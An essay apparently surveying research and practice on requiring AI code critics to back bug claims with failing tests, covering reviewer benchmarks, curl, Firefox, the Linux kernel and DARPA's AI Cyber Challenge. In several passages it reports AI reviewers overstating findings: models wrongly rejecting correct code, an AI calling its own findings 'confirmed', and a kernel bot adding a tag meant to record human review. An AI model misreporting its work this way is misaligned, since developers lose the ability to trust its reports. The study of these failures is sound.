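To write a test aimed at the engineer's intent, a language model first infers that intent from the code, title and summary of the change. It then lists mistakes someone could make in carrying it out and adds each one to a separate copy of the old code. The system writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on one of these faulty copies, then runs them on the engineer's actual change. This method produced a weak catch for 7.9% of the changes it tested, compared with 4.0% for the method whose tests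 are only meant to distinguish the new code from the old.

A method that finds more weak catches doesn't necessarily find more real bugs, since it may also find more false alarms. Becker and colleagues don't report how many real bugs each method caught.

Their review of 600 weak catches also found false alarms caused by faulty test data and by tests that used variables the change had removed. Models also wrote tests that required certain methods to be private (not callable from other parts of the program). Some tests used reflection, which lets a program inspect its own structure. Such tests often break when an engineer reorganises code without changing what it does.

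The team also listed signs of a real bug. One is a value that switches from true to false although nobody changed the expression that defines it. Another is any change in behaviour after a refactoring, which is meant to reorganise code without affecting its results.

They used these signs in an automatic assessor that applies fixed rules. They also asked several language models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to judge each weak catch from the test, its failure, the code change and the inferred intent. Discarding the catches that the models scored lowest reduced human review by about 70%.

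The models were right more than 98% of the time when they identified false alarms, but Becker and colleagues warn against relying on that figure because almost all the cases were false alarms. If 590 of the 600 had been, a program that called every case a false alarm would also have been right 98% of the time. They consider the 70% saving more important. They believe they missed no real bugs as a result of it, but they are judging from experience.

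Other results give the assessors mixed support. The rules and the models agreed no more often than chance about which cases were false alarms, though the researchers argue that the assessors may detect different things. The researchers also compared the assessors' scores for changes that human reviewers had accepted with their scores for changes that reviewers had not. The scores differed significantly in the expected direction in five of six comparisons for tests written to distinguish the new code from the old, but in only one of six for tests aimed at intent. The evidence is therefore weakest for the method that produced the most weak catches per test.

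The team put 41 cases to engineers, and eight were real bugs, a precision of 19.5% (95% confidence interval roughly 10% to 34%). Four of the eight would have caused serious failures. The other 33 cases were false alarms, even though each test passed on the old code, failed on the new code and looked convincing to a person.

The share of serious bugs may be high because the team focused on changes that another system had marked as risky. The researchers say they have too few cases to draw a firm conclusion. In two of the four less serious cases, engineers responded by adding code to guard against future failures, and in the other two, they abandoned the change.

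### Models that reject correct code

A test requirement would mainly target a critic's false claims about correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often models make such claims. They gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked whether each program met the task's requirement. The models couldn't run the code.

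The researchers asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a repair. On MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, the models wrongly rejected these shares of the correct programs:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
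| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Asking for an explanation doesn't reliably make a critic more careful. When GPT-4o had to explain its verdicts, it accepted no faulty MBPP programs, down from 19, but rejected many more correct ones. All five models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

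Models' explanations for wrongly rejecting programs suggest which false claims a test would remove. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of these explanations. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without a counterexample that anyone could check. In another 13.2%, it alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as using "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". A critic that had to find a failing input to support these claims would often discover that the program gives the right result.

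Requiring a test protects less against the 14.1% of explanations that added a requirement and the 11.7% that misread one, because a critic can write a failing test based on either mistake, like the `/safedir` subdirectory test.

Jin and Chen tried filtering the models' verdicts with executable evidence, though they didn't ask the models for failing tests. When a model rejected a program and proposed a repair, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both versions passed and gave the same results, or if only the original passed, the filter overturned the rejection. If only the repair passed, the rejection stood. If both failed, the model could reconsider up to twice.

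On average, the five models rejected 28.9% of correct MBPP programs, down from 69.0%. On HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks, the share fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. In most cases, the filter let through slightly more faulty programs. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 3.1% of faulty HumanEval programs, up from 1.9%.

These are large improvements, but the filter relied on the benchmark's trusted tests, which a reviewer of new code usually lacks. The extra tests may also have caused some of the remaining errors. If GPT-4o wrote a test with a wrong expected result, a correct program could fail it while a needless "repair" passed.

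A model can also correctly reject a faulty program but give the wrong reason. For each correct rejection, Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to compare the model's explanation with the known bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the right type of cause in 58–75% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and the right symptom in 92–98%. Symptoms were much easier to match because they were broad categories, such as incorrect output or a program that never stops.

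In one example, a function for counting digits stopped when the remaining number reached 12 instead of 0. The model's critique was right that the function stopped too early but wrong that part of the digit-counting logic was missing, since the only fault was the 12. A test that expects 5 for the input 12345 would fail, which would prove that the function has a bug but wouldn't support the model's explanation. A developer should accept the test and still look for the cause independently.

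### Does a false test mislead people more than a false comment?

Zhao and colleagues built AnyPoC on the view that a bad proof of concept is worse than none, but they didn't test how a bad one affects readers. A reader may stop checking after seeing a test fail, especially if it prints a message reporting a bug. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), test programs written by a language model print "BUG FOUND" when they detect a problem, but the condition that triggers the message may be wrong. However, a test also gives the reader something specific to dispute, unlike a comment that the logic "seems incomplete".

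Most participants in the TiCoder study noticed obviously wrong expected results, and engineers at Meta quickly dismissed false alarms about their own code. This evidence is only indirect, because neither study compared a false test with a false comment.

The total number of false claims that people accept also depends on how many reach them. If readers believe a share *a* of false comments and a share *b* of false claims that come with a test, requiring a test reduces the number they accept whenever:

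*f × b < a*

Suppose readers believe 20% of false comments when no test is required. If the critic can attach a failing test to only 10% of its false claims, requiring one reduces the number readers believe, even if every such test fools them. But in the AnyPoC experiment, Claude Code produced a proof of concept for 96% of false reports. With a critic like that, the requirement leads readers to believe more false claims overall if they believe more than 21% of those that come with a test.

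Each mistake may also do more harm when it comes with a test. A developer who changes correct code to pass an incorrect test may then add that test to the project's test suite, where it will fail whenever someone restores the correct behaviour.

A bad test can also lead a reader to dismiss a real bug. In the AnyPoC experiment, 51 of Claude Code's 143 invalid proofs of concept (36%) were for real bug reports.

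## What happens to nitpicks when a test is required?

A test can expose a hallucinated bug because the critic's claim about the code is false. But nitpicks are often true, so a test can't disprove them. For example, no test will refute a correct complaint about a spelling mistake in a code comment.

Requiring a test removes a nitpick only if the critic can't find an input on which the code appears to misbehave. Complaints about style and wording usually disappear, because acting on them wouldn't change the code's results. A complaint about how the code handles a particular input can survive, however unlikely that input is.

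Proving that a nitpick is correct doesn't make it worth reading. In the formula that Trębacz and colleagues use to weigh review comments, a comment that is certain to be correct carries no risk of a false alarm, but somebody still has to read and check it. If that takes two minutes and the correction saves one, the team loses a minute. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook, which may not be worth pointing out.

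### Three tests for a short encryption program

McAleese and colleagues print CriticGPT's comments on another answer to the encryption task from Perry and colleagues' study. This participant used Fernet, a ready-made encryption scheme in a Python library. Slightly shortened, the program was:

```python
def encrypt(message, key):
    return Fernet(key).encrypt(message.encode())

def decrypt(message, key):
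    return Fernet(key).decrypt(message)
```

Fernet works on bytes, so `encrypt` first converts the text with `encode`. CriticGPT commented that `decrypt` never converts the bytes back into text. A critic could support that comment with this test:

```python
key = Fernet.generate_key()

def test_returns_original_text():
    assert decrypt(encrypt("a", key), key) == "a"
```

The function returns `b"a"`, which Python treats as different from `"a"`, so the test fails every time. The test is fair because someone who encrypts and then decrypts a string would expect the same string back. A program that used the result in a greeting could print "Hello b'Ana'", so the difference matters even if it looks small.

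CriticGPT also complained that the program assumes the message is a string and doesn't handle errors if it isn't, or if the conversion to bytes fails. The first part of that complaint could become this test:

```python
def test_rejects_number():
    with pytest.raises(TypeError):
        encrypt(42, key)
```

The test fails because the program raises an `AttributeError` instead of a `TypeError` when given 42. But the task specified that the input would be a string, so 42 isn't allowed and the test is invalid. The program already rejects 42, so only the type of error is at issue. CriticGPT's remark about missing error handling was true, but writing it as a test turns it into a false claim that the program has a bug.

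The other part of the complaint is harder to dismiss, because some Python strings can't be converted:

```python
def test_accepts_unusual_string():
    encrypt("\ud800", key)
```

The string `"\ud800"` contains half of a two-part code for a character. Python allows this in a string, but `encode` raises an error on it. The task was to write a function that encrypts a given string, with no exceptions stated, so a strict reader would have to accept this as a valid failing test. Most users will never enter such a string, but Python uses similar half-codes for parts of file names that it can't decode as text, so a backup program that encrypts file names might encounter one.

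All three tests fail when run. Checking that the input is allowed rules out the test with the number 42, but someone still has to judge whether the unusual string matters to the program's users.

A critic might also object that `decrypt` calls its input `message`, although that input is encrypted. Running the code can't support that objection, but the critic could write a test that searches the source text for that name. In the database example from *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, where the test looks for the word `TextField`, Claude Code noticed the same length limit as the human reviewer but suggested raising it, and the resulting repair failed the test. If a team allows tests like this, a critic that prefers one solution can present every other solution as buggy.

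### Valid bugs that nobody would report

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues measured how often a tested bug report is correct but too minor to send. In property-based testing, a developer states a property that should hold for every allowed input, and a tool searches for an input that breaks it. For an encryption program, the property could be that decrypting an encrypted string returns the original. For a sorting function, it could be that no item in the result is larger than the next.

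The researchers had an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 read each module's code and documentation, propose properties, and test them with a Python tool called Hypothesis. If a test failed and the agent judged the failure to be a real bug, it wrote a report containing the test, the failing input and a short script to reproduce the problem. The agent ran on 933 modules from 100 Python packages and produced 984 reports.

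Two of the researchers used a language model to score all the reports, removed the lowest-scoring fifth, and reviewed a random sample of 50 from the rest. For each report, they asked whether the bug was valid and whether they would reasonably report it to the package's maintainers. They later wrote a stricter scoring guide and reviewed the 21 reports that the model gave full marks.

| Reports reviewed | Valid | Valid and worth reporting |
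|---|---|---|
| 50 sampled reports | 28 (56%) | 16 (32%) |
| 21 reports with the top score | 18 (86%) | 17 (81%) |

In the random sample, 12 of the 28 valid bugs (43%) weren't worth reporting, even though the agent had instructions to reject extreme inputs that broke unstated assumptions and to consider whether a failure would affect real users. The agent cost $5.56 per report, which works out to $9.93 per valid bug and about $17 per bug worth reporting, excluding reviewers' pay.

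The percentages are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the share worth reporting runs from 19% to 45%. The two reviewers often disagreed before settling on a joint answer, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also weren't experts in most of the packages.

The size of a bug can be a poor guide to how serious it is. One of the agent's reports was about a missing parenthesis in a function that produces colour codes for web pages. The omission, which may sound like a nitpick, made the colour code invalid. In another report, the agent showed that NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that can only be positive. The maintainers accepted fixes for both bugs.

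Other reports expected behaviour that the code was never meant to have. The agent expected a class called `LookupDict` to behave like an ordinary Python dictionary because of its name and because it inherits from Python's `dict`. A maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it wasn't meant to. In another case, the agent complained that a function for calculating Easter returned 19 April 2480, a Friday. The function gave the date in the older Julian calendar, while Python worked out the weekday using the modern one, in which the same day is Sunday 5 May. The maintainers said that the behaviour was intended, though they agreed it was confusing.

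Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues conclude in a later post, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, that only a library's maintainers can decide which property is correct when the code depends on an unstated assumption.

### Which comments developers act on

Developers often act on minor comments, probably because doing so is easy. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 AI review comments in 341 Python projects on GitHub. People marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

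The researchers also counted comments as useful if a person resolved them or said they had made the change. By this measure, about 74% of comments on matters such as documentation, naming and code structure were useful, compared with 67% of comments on how the program works. The rate was highest, at 84%, for a small group of 653 comments that gave no explanation, most of which concerned simple matters such as documentation and layout.

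Part of this difference may come from the critics. Most of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, while Copilot commented on a wider range of issues and had the highest resolution rate overall. Developers may also use the tools differently.

Including a code change that people can apply directly seems to help, since they acted on 75.5% of comments that had one and 64.6% of the rest. They tended to act slightly less often on comments that described a hypothetical situation or an edge case than on those that cited a rule or an example. A developer can accept a spelling correction at once, but has to think about whether an odd input could ever occur.

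The comments developers act on differ from the ones they say they value. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) cites a survey by Turzo and Bosu in which practitioners considered comments on functional defects, validation and logic among the most useful, and comments on documentation, code organisation and visual presentation less useful.

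Developers seldom explain why they ignore a comment. Cynthia and colleagues found 15,652 comments that nobody had marked as resolved, and only 1,056 of them had received a reply. They examined discussions of 470 unresolved comments and found only 11 that developers had dismissed as having little value. In another 37 discussions, developers said the behaviour the AI had criticised was what they wanted. The 11 dismissals probably understate how often developers consider a comment trivial, because they may move on without replying.

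Resolution rates also vary between studies. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study at one company, found that developers labelled 73.8% of AI comments as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues cite an earlier study by Goldman and colleagues in which about 60–70% remained unresolved.

A resolved comment may describe a problem that is still there. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity below 1. A reviewer reports that it accepts −3, and the developer changes it to reject negative numbers. The function now rejects −3 but still accepts zero.

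*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 53% of developers said that AI comments were too wordy or complex, and 39% said there were too many. However, their most frequent complaint was that the comments were incomplete. A test requirement that leaves developers with fewer comments could make that problem worse.

### What else the requirement removes

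Requiring a test can exclude useful advice about design along with trivial complaints about style. *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?* (2025) sorted the code changes that developers proposed to each other in reviews. Improvements, such as making code simpler, faster or easier to maintain, accounted for 48.5%, documentation for 26.4%, style for 17.1% and fixes for about 8%. A critic might demonstrate a speed improvement with a timing test, but the requirement would exclude most of the other improvements, as well as suggestions about spacing.

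The loss may be smaller when people review code written by AI. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) found that 38.5% of 19,007 review comments on such code concerned correctness, logic or new features, while 10.3% concerned style. But many comments in the largest group may be feature requests, and a test for one of those would show only that the feature is missing.

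The practitioners in Turzo and Bosu's survey also put suggestions for a different approach among the five most useful types of comment. These suggestions often concern code that already gives the right results. For example, if a reviewer points out that a standard library could replace 200 lines of a team's own code, the team may save years of maintenance.

### Ranking comments or limiting the requirement

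A team could rank comments by severity and show developers only the most important. When Maaz and colleagues ranked reports this way, 17 of the 18 valid bugs among the top-scoring reports were worth reporting, compared with 16 of 28 in the random sample. Every report already had a test, so the improvement came from the ranking.

A strict cut-off can discard many useful reports. If 32% of the roughly 787 reports the researchers sampled from were worth sending, the top-scoring group contained only 17 of about 250 useful reports, or about 7%. A lower cut-off would keep more of them but would probably also let through more trivial and false reports. A critic's ranking of its own comments also needs checking, since CriticGPT sometimes overstated the severity of minor issues.

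Another option is to require a test only when a comment claims that the code behaves wrongly. The critic would need a test to say that `decrypt` returns the wrong type of value, but could suggest a better name for its input without one. This would keep both design advice and nitpicks. A critic could also avoid the requirement by describing a suspected bug vaguely, such as by calling the error handling "fragile". A reviewer would have to treat that as a claim about behaviour and ask for an input that makes the code fail.

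The two approaches work better together. For a claim about behaviour, the critic should supply a test and say where the input might realistically come from. For the unusual string in the encryption program, file names would be a reasonable answer if the program handles them. For a comment about design, the critic should explain what the change would make easier or safer. The team can then rank both kinds of comment and limit how many it shows.

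Teams can already adjust what their reviewers look for. The review instructions OpenAI supplies with Codex cover maintainability as well as correctness, performance and security. In the survey, 55% of developers said they used project- or team-specific instructions to make AI reviews more precise. A team working on a short-lived experiment might switch off design comments, while one maintaining a library for many years would have good reason to keep them.

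## What has happened when AI bug reports to software projects came with reproducers?

A company can tell its own critic what to look for and what evidence to attach. An open-source project has less control, because anyone can run a critic on its public code and send in the results. Its maintainers then have to work out which reports are true.

### curl: less junk, more reports

The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. By early 2026, it was getting so many unfounded AI-written reports that the maintainers struggled to keep up. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, seven submissions arrived within a 16-hour period in January and 20 in the first weeks of the year.

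LWN, a Linux news site, describes several remedies that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had already tried. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters failed because they could open new accounts, and public shaming only partly worked.

The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February. In March, it returned to accepting them through the platform HackerOne, after finding GitHub inadequate. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports have not been a problem since then, although reports arrive about twice as often as in 2025.

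Most of the reports still don't describe a security flaw. In the week to 11 April, curl received seven reports and confirmed one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly notes. He considered the quality high, but many reports described ordinary bugs, and several recent ones turned out to be about unclear documentation. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of his April post, puts the confirmed share at about 15–16%, which means the maintainers have to check six or seven reports on average to find one vulnerability.

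In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that by late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports were typically long and detailed, and with so many to check, he was working more than he ever had. The checking does find real flaws. The release due on 14 October fixes 22 vulnerabilities, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

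None of the changes described here required reporters to attach a reproducer, so curl's experience can't show what such a rule would achieve. Requiring one wouldn't have removed the reports of ordinary bugs, since those bugs were real. But a reproducer would give maintainers stronger evidence than a critic's own assurance. In *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Tsai quotes Stenberg on an AI review of curl that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The word amused Stenberg because the AI had applied it to its own findings.

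### Firefox: 112 reports with test cases

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received reports with much better evidence. In early 2026, Anthropic spent two weeks using Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's code for flaws, as Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*.

Claude reported its first flaw after 20 minutes. One Anthropic researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine, and two others confirmed it before the team sent Mozilla a description and a proposed fix. By then, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. After seeing a few more checked reports, Mozilla encouraged the team to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one by hand.

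Anthropic eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports. They led to 22 confirmed vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes the roughly 90 other reports as non-security issues. About a fifth of the reports described a security flaw, which is close to curl's rate. But the 22 vulnerabilities don't include every real bug, because a crash can be worth fixing even if no attacker could use it.

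Mozilla credited the test cases with making this volume of reports manageable. SC Media's *Mozilla fixes 22 Firefox vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic's Claude AI* quotes it as saying the reports included "minimal test cases that allowed our security team to quickly verify" each issue. A secondary account, *AI Outruns Human Hackers*, says engineers could verify each issue within hours, but Mozilla's quoted statement doesn't specify a time.

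Mozilla told Anthropic that, along with the test cases, detailed proofs of concept and proposed repairs made the results easier to trust. Its engineers explained which kinds of test case they cared about, and Anthropic adjusted what it sent. Claude also had tools for checking its own work during the search, so it could discard some mistakes before anyone at Mozilla saw them. Maintainers might be less receptive to an anonymous reporter who attached a crashing input but did none of this.

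### The Linux kernel: a rule for security reports

*Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists a reproducer among the things that are "absolutely necessary" in any security report, along with the affected versions, a description and the conditions that trigger the bug. If an AI tool can't produce a working reproducer, the documentation advises seriously doubting whether the report is valid.

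Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, proposed the kernel documentation's section on AI in May 2026. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, writes that a significant fraction of reports to the security team now come from AI-assisted reviews, and that maintainers sometimes have to ignore them because they are so poor. Unverified reports often lack context and speculate about consequences, while reports usually meet the team's standards when the reporter has verified both the bug and the fix. The documentation describes the developers' experience but gives no count of reports, confirmed bugs or hours spent checking.

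The rule is based on the claim that an issue nobody can reproduce isn't exploitable and therefore isn't a security bug. That claim is too strong, because whether anyone can reproduce a bug depends partly on their tools, as ReproCue's results on kernel bugs showed. The rule is still a reasonable way to divide scarce time.

Reproducers can also be dangerous to share. The security team has noticed that several researchers often find the same bug with AI on the same day, so the documentation says to treat such bugs as public. It also says that researchers should mention that a reproducer exists but give it only to maintainers who ask. Other developers who read the public report then have to judge the bug from the description.

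Kernel developers also receive reports from Sashiko, the AI reviewer whose findings ReproCue tried to reproduce. It writes comments on proposed changes, and the developers disagree about its value. At its launch in March 2026, it had found 53% of 1,000 past bugs that human reviewers had missed, with an estimated false positive rate of around 20%, according to ThreatCluster's *Sashiko AI Tool Enhances Linux Kernel Code Review Process* (2026).

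Two months later, the maintainer Krzysztof Kozlowski complained about Sashiko's many false positives and misleading comments. He also objected, in *Stop false review statements* (Kozlowski, 2026), to the bot adding a tag that is supposed to record a human's review. Another maintainer, Danilo Krummrich, replied that he liked Sashiko and found its feedback on C code decent, though it seemed to him weaker on Rust.

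Theodore Tso compared Sashiko to an older Intel bot that tests kernel changes and reports regressions, which are things that used to work and now fail. Developers welcomed the Intel bot's reports because they were useful and contained few false alarms, and Tso thought developers should treat Sashiko the same way. The comparison is imperfect because Intel's bot reports the results of tests it has run, while a developer who doubts one of Sashiko's comments may have to write the test.

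False comments can also do harm when developers believe them. In a reader comment on LWN titled *False positive identification rate*, iabervon (2026) points out that catching half of all bugs wouldn't improve the kernel if false comments led developers to introduce twice as many. Another reader replied that Sashiko was rarely wrong when it firmly called something a bug, but less reliable when it sounded unsure. Neither reader gives a count to support these opinions.

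### The AI Cyber Challenge: points for a crash

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, required evidence in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching for and repairing flaws planted in real open-source projects, without human help.

The scoring guide for the AIxCC competition (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input crash the program through a supplied harness. To score for finding one, a system had to submit an input that reliably caused the crash when the organisers ran it. This proof earned up to 2 points, and a working repair earned up to 6. Both values fell by as much as half over time, and a system could earn more by correctly linking a proof to its repair.

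The organisers then multiplied a team's points on each project by:

*accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴*

Here *r* is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A system that was right half the time lost only about 6% of its points, while one that was right a quarter of the time lost about 32%. These penalties could still decide places, as when the security company Theori lost 16.3 points and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. But a maintainer who had to check every submission by hand would probably want a much harsher rule.

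In the final, systems could also submit a repair without a proof, whereas in the 2024 semifinal they had to find a crash before repairing it. The organisers of the final tested each repair against crashing inputs from all the teams and their own. A repair that stopped none of these crashes earned no points and reduced the team's accuracy, even if it fixed a real flaw that nobody had triggered. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that a repair with a proof earned significantly more points than one without.

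Three teams tried repairs without proofs, but limited their number and held them back until late. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes one program that contained the same memory error in five places. Some systems recognised the pattern and repaired places where they had found no crash. But in another project, no team repaired four of the flaws because no system had triggered them.

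The competition's organisers also sent out 13 written bug reports without crashing inputs, of which eight were true and five false. Some systems accepted a report mainly when it matched a crash they had found, while others asked a language model to decide.

| Team | Main basis for judging | Reports judged | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Matching crash | 1 | 1 |
| Fuzzing Brain | Matching crash, with a model as backup | 7 | 7 |
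| Team Atlanta | Matching crash | 8 | 6 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | A model's judgement, with crashes as backup | 13 | 10 |
| Shellphish | A model's judgement | 13 | 9 |

The first three were right in 14 of 16 judgments (88%), and the other two in 19 of 26 (73%). The crash-based systems judged fewer reports because they had no way to declare one false. Team Atlanta's two mistakes came from matching a real crash to a false report, so a real crash can still be taken as evidence for the wrong claim. The numbers are very small. Trail of Bits' system also stopped working partway through the final, which may be why it judged only one report.

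Altogether, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA also counted 18 flaws that nobody had planted, though Zhang and colleagues later put that number at 25. Systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152.

Software could rerun the crashes, but people took much longer to judge the repairs. After the competition, Zhang and colleagues gave two AI repair agents the crashing inputs, then automatically checked whether each repaired program built, ran on the original input without crashing and passed its existing tests. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code repairs that passed these checks, and 26 of the 57 from the other agent. Their review took two person-weeks. Both agents used a model from February 2025, so a current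 one might make fewer mistakes.

### Why crashes are the easy case

These projects could use crashes as evidence, which many code reviewers can't. A crash is wrong in almost any program, so Mozilla's engineers could run an input and see the problem without first agreeing on what Firefox should have done. The AI Cyber Challenge made a crash part of its definition of a vulnerability. This approach suits memory errors in languages such as C and C++, especially when the program runs with a memory checker.

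A logic error may leave no such sign. One of the rejected fixes stopped a crash in an image library but produced wrong colours at the edges of images. It passed every automatic check because the program ran normally and no existing test covered those colours.

A tool can sometimes turn a logic error into a visible failure. The competition's planted flaws included file paths that led outside a permitted directory, much like the `/safedir` bug. A tool can detect forbidden file access and stop the program, if somebody has written the rule into it. This works for rules that many programs share, but not for a question specific to one program, such as whether a shop's discount on orders above £50 should also cover an order of exactly £50.

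Mozilla's invitation to send reports in bulk would therefore be risky for errors of this kind. Running 112 such tests might take minutes, but somebody would still have to decide what the code was meant to do in each case. The curl reports that turned out to be about unclear documentation required this kind of work, since a maintainer had to decide whether the code or its description was wrong.

### Evidence or better models?

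AI bug reports improved while models were also improving quickly, so it is hard to tell how much reproducers helped. At curl, report quality rose even though none of the described changes required a reproducer. Better models are a likely reason, but curl had also just stopped paying for reports, which removed a motive for sending junk. Anthropic's Firefox reports had good test cases, but they also came from a strong model and a team of experts, and nobody sent Mozilla a similar batch without tests for comparison.

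The AI Cyber Challenge shows that performance can improve a great deal without a stricter demand for evidence. Systems found 37% of the planted flaws in the 2024 semifinal and 86% in the final a year later. Both rounds required a demonstrated crash, and the organisers had slightly relaxed the rules for the final. Better models probably contributed to the gain, as did another year of engineering, more freedom in how teams ran their systems, and the elimination of all but the seven best teams.

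The same requirement can also have different effects with a better model, which may reproduce more real bugs or make more false claims look reproducible. The competition's 13 written reports offer the closest thing to a test of evidence apart from model quality, because all the systems judged them in the same final. But the teams used different models and tools, so the higher accuracy of the crash-based systems is only weak evidence that relying on crashes made them more accurate.

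## Does a test still help when the reviewer cannot follow the code?

Mozilla's engineers knew Firefox's code, so Claude's test cases mainly saved them time. Other reviewers may face a program that is too long or complex for them to follow, or that belongs to a field they don't know. A failing test would help them most if they could judge it without understanding the program.

### Judging one answer instead of the whole program

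Suppose a test shows that a booking program charges £240 for two £80 tickets. A reviewer who knows there are no extra fees can see the mistake without reading any code, however long the program is and whatever language it uses. This is the main attraction of failing tests for scalable oversight, because models may write programs that nobody can review line by line, but many of the individual outputs will still be easy to check. APEL's results support this, since students who had never used SQL matched database experts once the system combined their answers.

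Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* that a test writer needs the right answer for only one input, which can be much easier to find than a method that works for every input.

In *ATGen*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view. They argue that predicting the right output takes about as much reasoning as writing the program, because both require a thorough understanding of how outputs depend on inputs. Their claim is about models, but a person checking an expected result can face the same difficulty.

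Suppose a program counts the ways to make a sum from British coins, which are worth 1p, 2p, 5p, 10p, 20p, 50p, £1 and £2, but the programmer forgot the £2 coin. The program is right for every sum below £2, such as 5p, for which a reader can list all four ways. The smallest input that exposes the bug is £2, for which the program returns 73,681 instead of 73,682. A test with that input is valid and very short, but hardly anyone could confirm the expected result by hand. The critic would do better to write that the £2 coin is missing from the program's list, which a reader can check at a glance.

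Tests can therefore replace an understanding of the code when the specification gives the answer almost directly, as it often does for prices, permissions, sorting and simple text handling. They can't when the only way to find the answer is to do the computation, as with large counts, weather forecasts and engineering simulations. Contest problems are often of this second kind, and the contractors who judged contest solutions with CriticGPT's critiques were much less accurate on harder problems.

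### What can stand in for the reader's knowledge

A slow but simple program can supply an answer that the reader doesn't know. For the coins, this one is enough:

```python
def ways(total, coins):
    if total == 0:
        return 1
    if total < 0 or not coins:
        return 0
    return ways(total - coins[0], coins) + ways(total, coins[1:])
```

A simple recursive program can count the combinations by either using the first coin or ruling it out, then adding up the ways that work. It would be too slow for large sums, but it can handle £2. A version that listed the combinations would be even more useful, because it would show that the faulty program misses only the single £2 coin, which the reader can judge without counting anything.

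Someone still has to check that the simple program is correct. In the REFUTE experiments, most of the false counterexamples came from mistakes in simple programs that the models had written. A reviewer who can't read even six lines of code would need a colleague to check the program.

Sometimes the right answer has a property that is easy to check. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but if a program returns 83 and 97, anyone with a calculator can see that they multiply to 8,051. The right factors are 89 and 97. Checking such a property may catch only some wrong answers. A program that returned 1 and 8,633 would pass the multiplication check without finding the prime factors.

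A critic can also look for an input on which two programs disagree. Suppose one payroll program rounds £2.345 to £2.34 and another rounds it to £2.35. The reviewer then knows to ask how half pennies should be rounded, but needs the company's rounding rule to answer. Even when two programs agree, both may be wrong.

Comparing many programs can help even when nobody knows the correct answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, had a small model write 32 solutions to each contest problem and one test for each solution. They ran every test on every solution and chose the solution that passed the most. A single solution was correct 28.6% of the time, and the chosen one 43.0% of the time. Choosing with the problems' public tests worked slightly better, at 46.0%.

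Xu and colleagues also worked out when this method is reliable. Let *α* be the share of tests that reject a correct program because the expected result is wrong. Let *δ* be the share that a wrong program fails and a correct one passes, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If *δ* is larger than *α*, at least one of the *N* programs is correct, and the *K* tests are independent, then:

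*chance of choosing a wrong program ≤ (N − 1) × e^(−K(δ − α)²/2)*

With 16 programs, *δ* = 0.3 and *α* = 0.1, 286 tests are enough to guarantee a chance of at most 5%. If *α* rises to 0.25, the guarantee requires 4,564 tests. The formula is conservative, so fewer tests may be enough in practice. However, it assumes independence, which does not hold when a model misunderstands the task and repeats its mistake from test to test.

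### How training on approval affected human judgement

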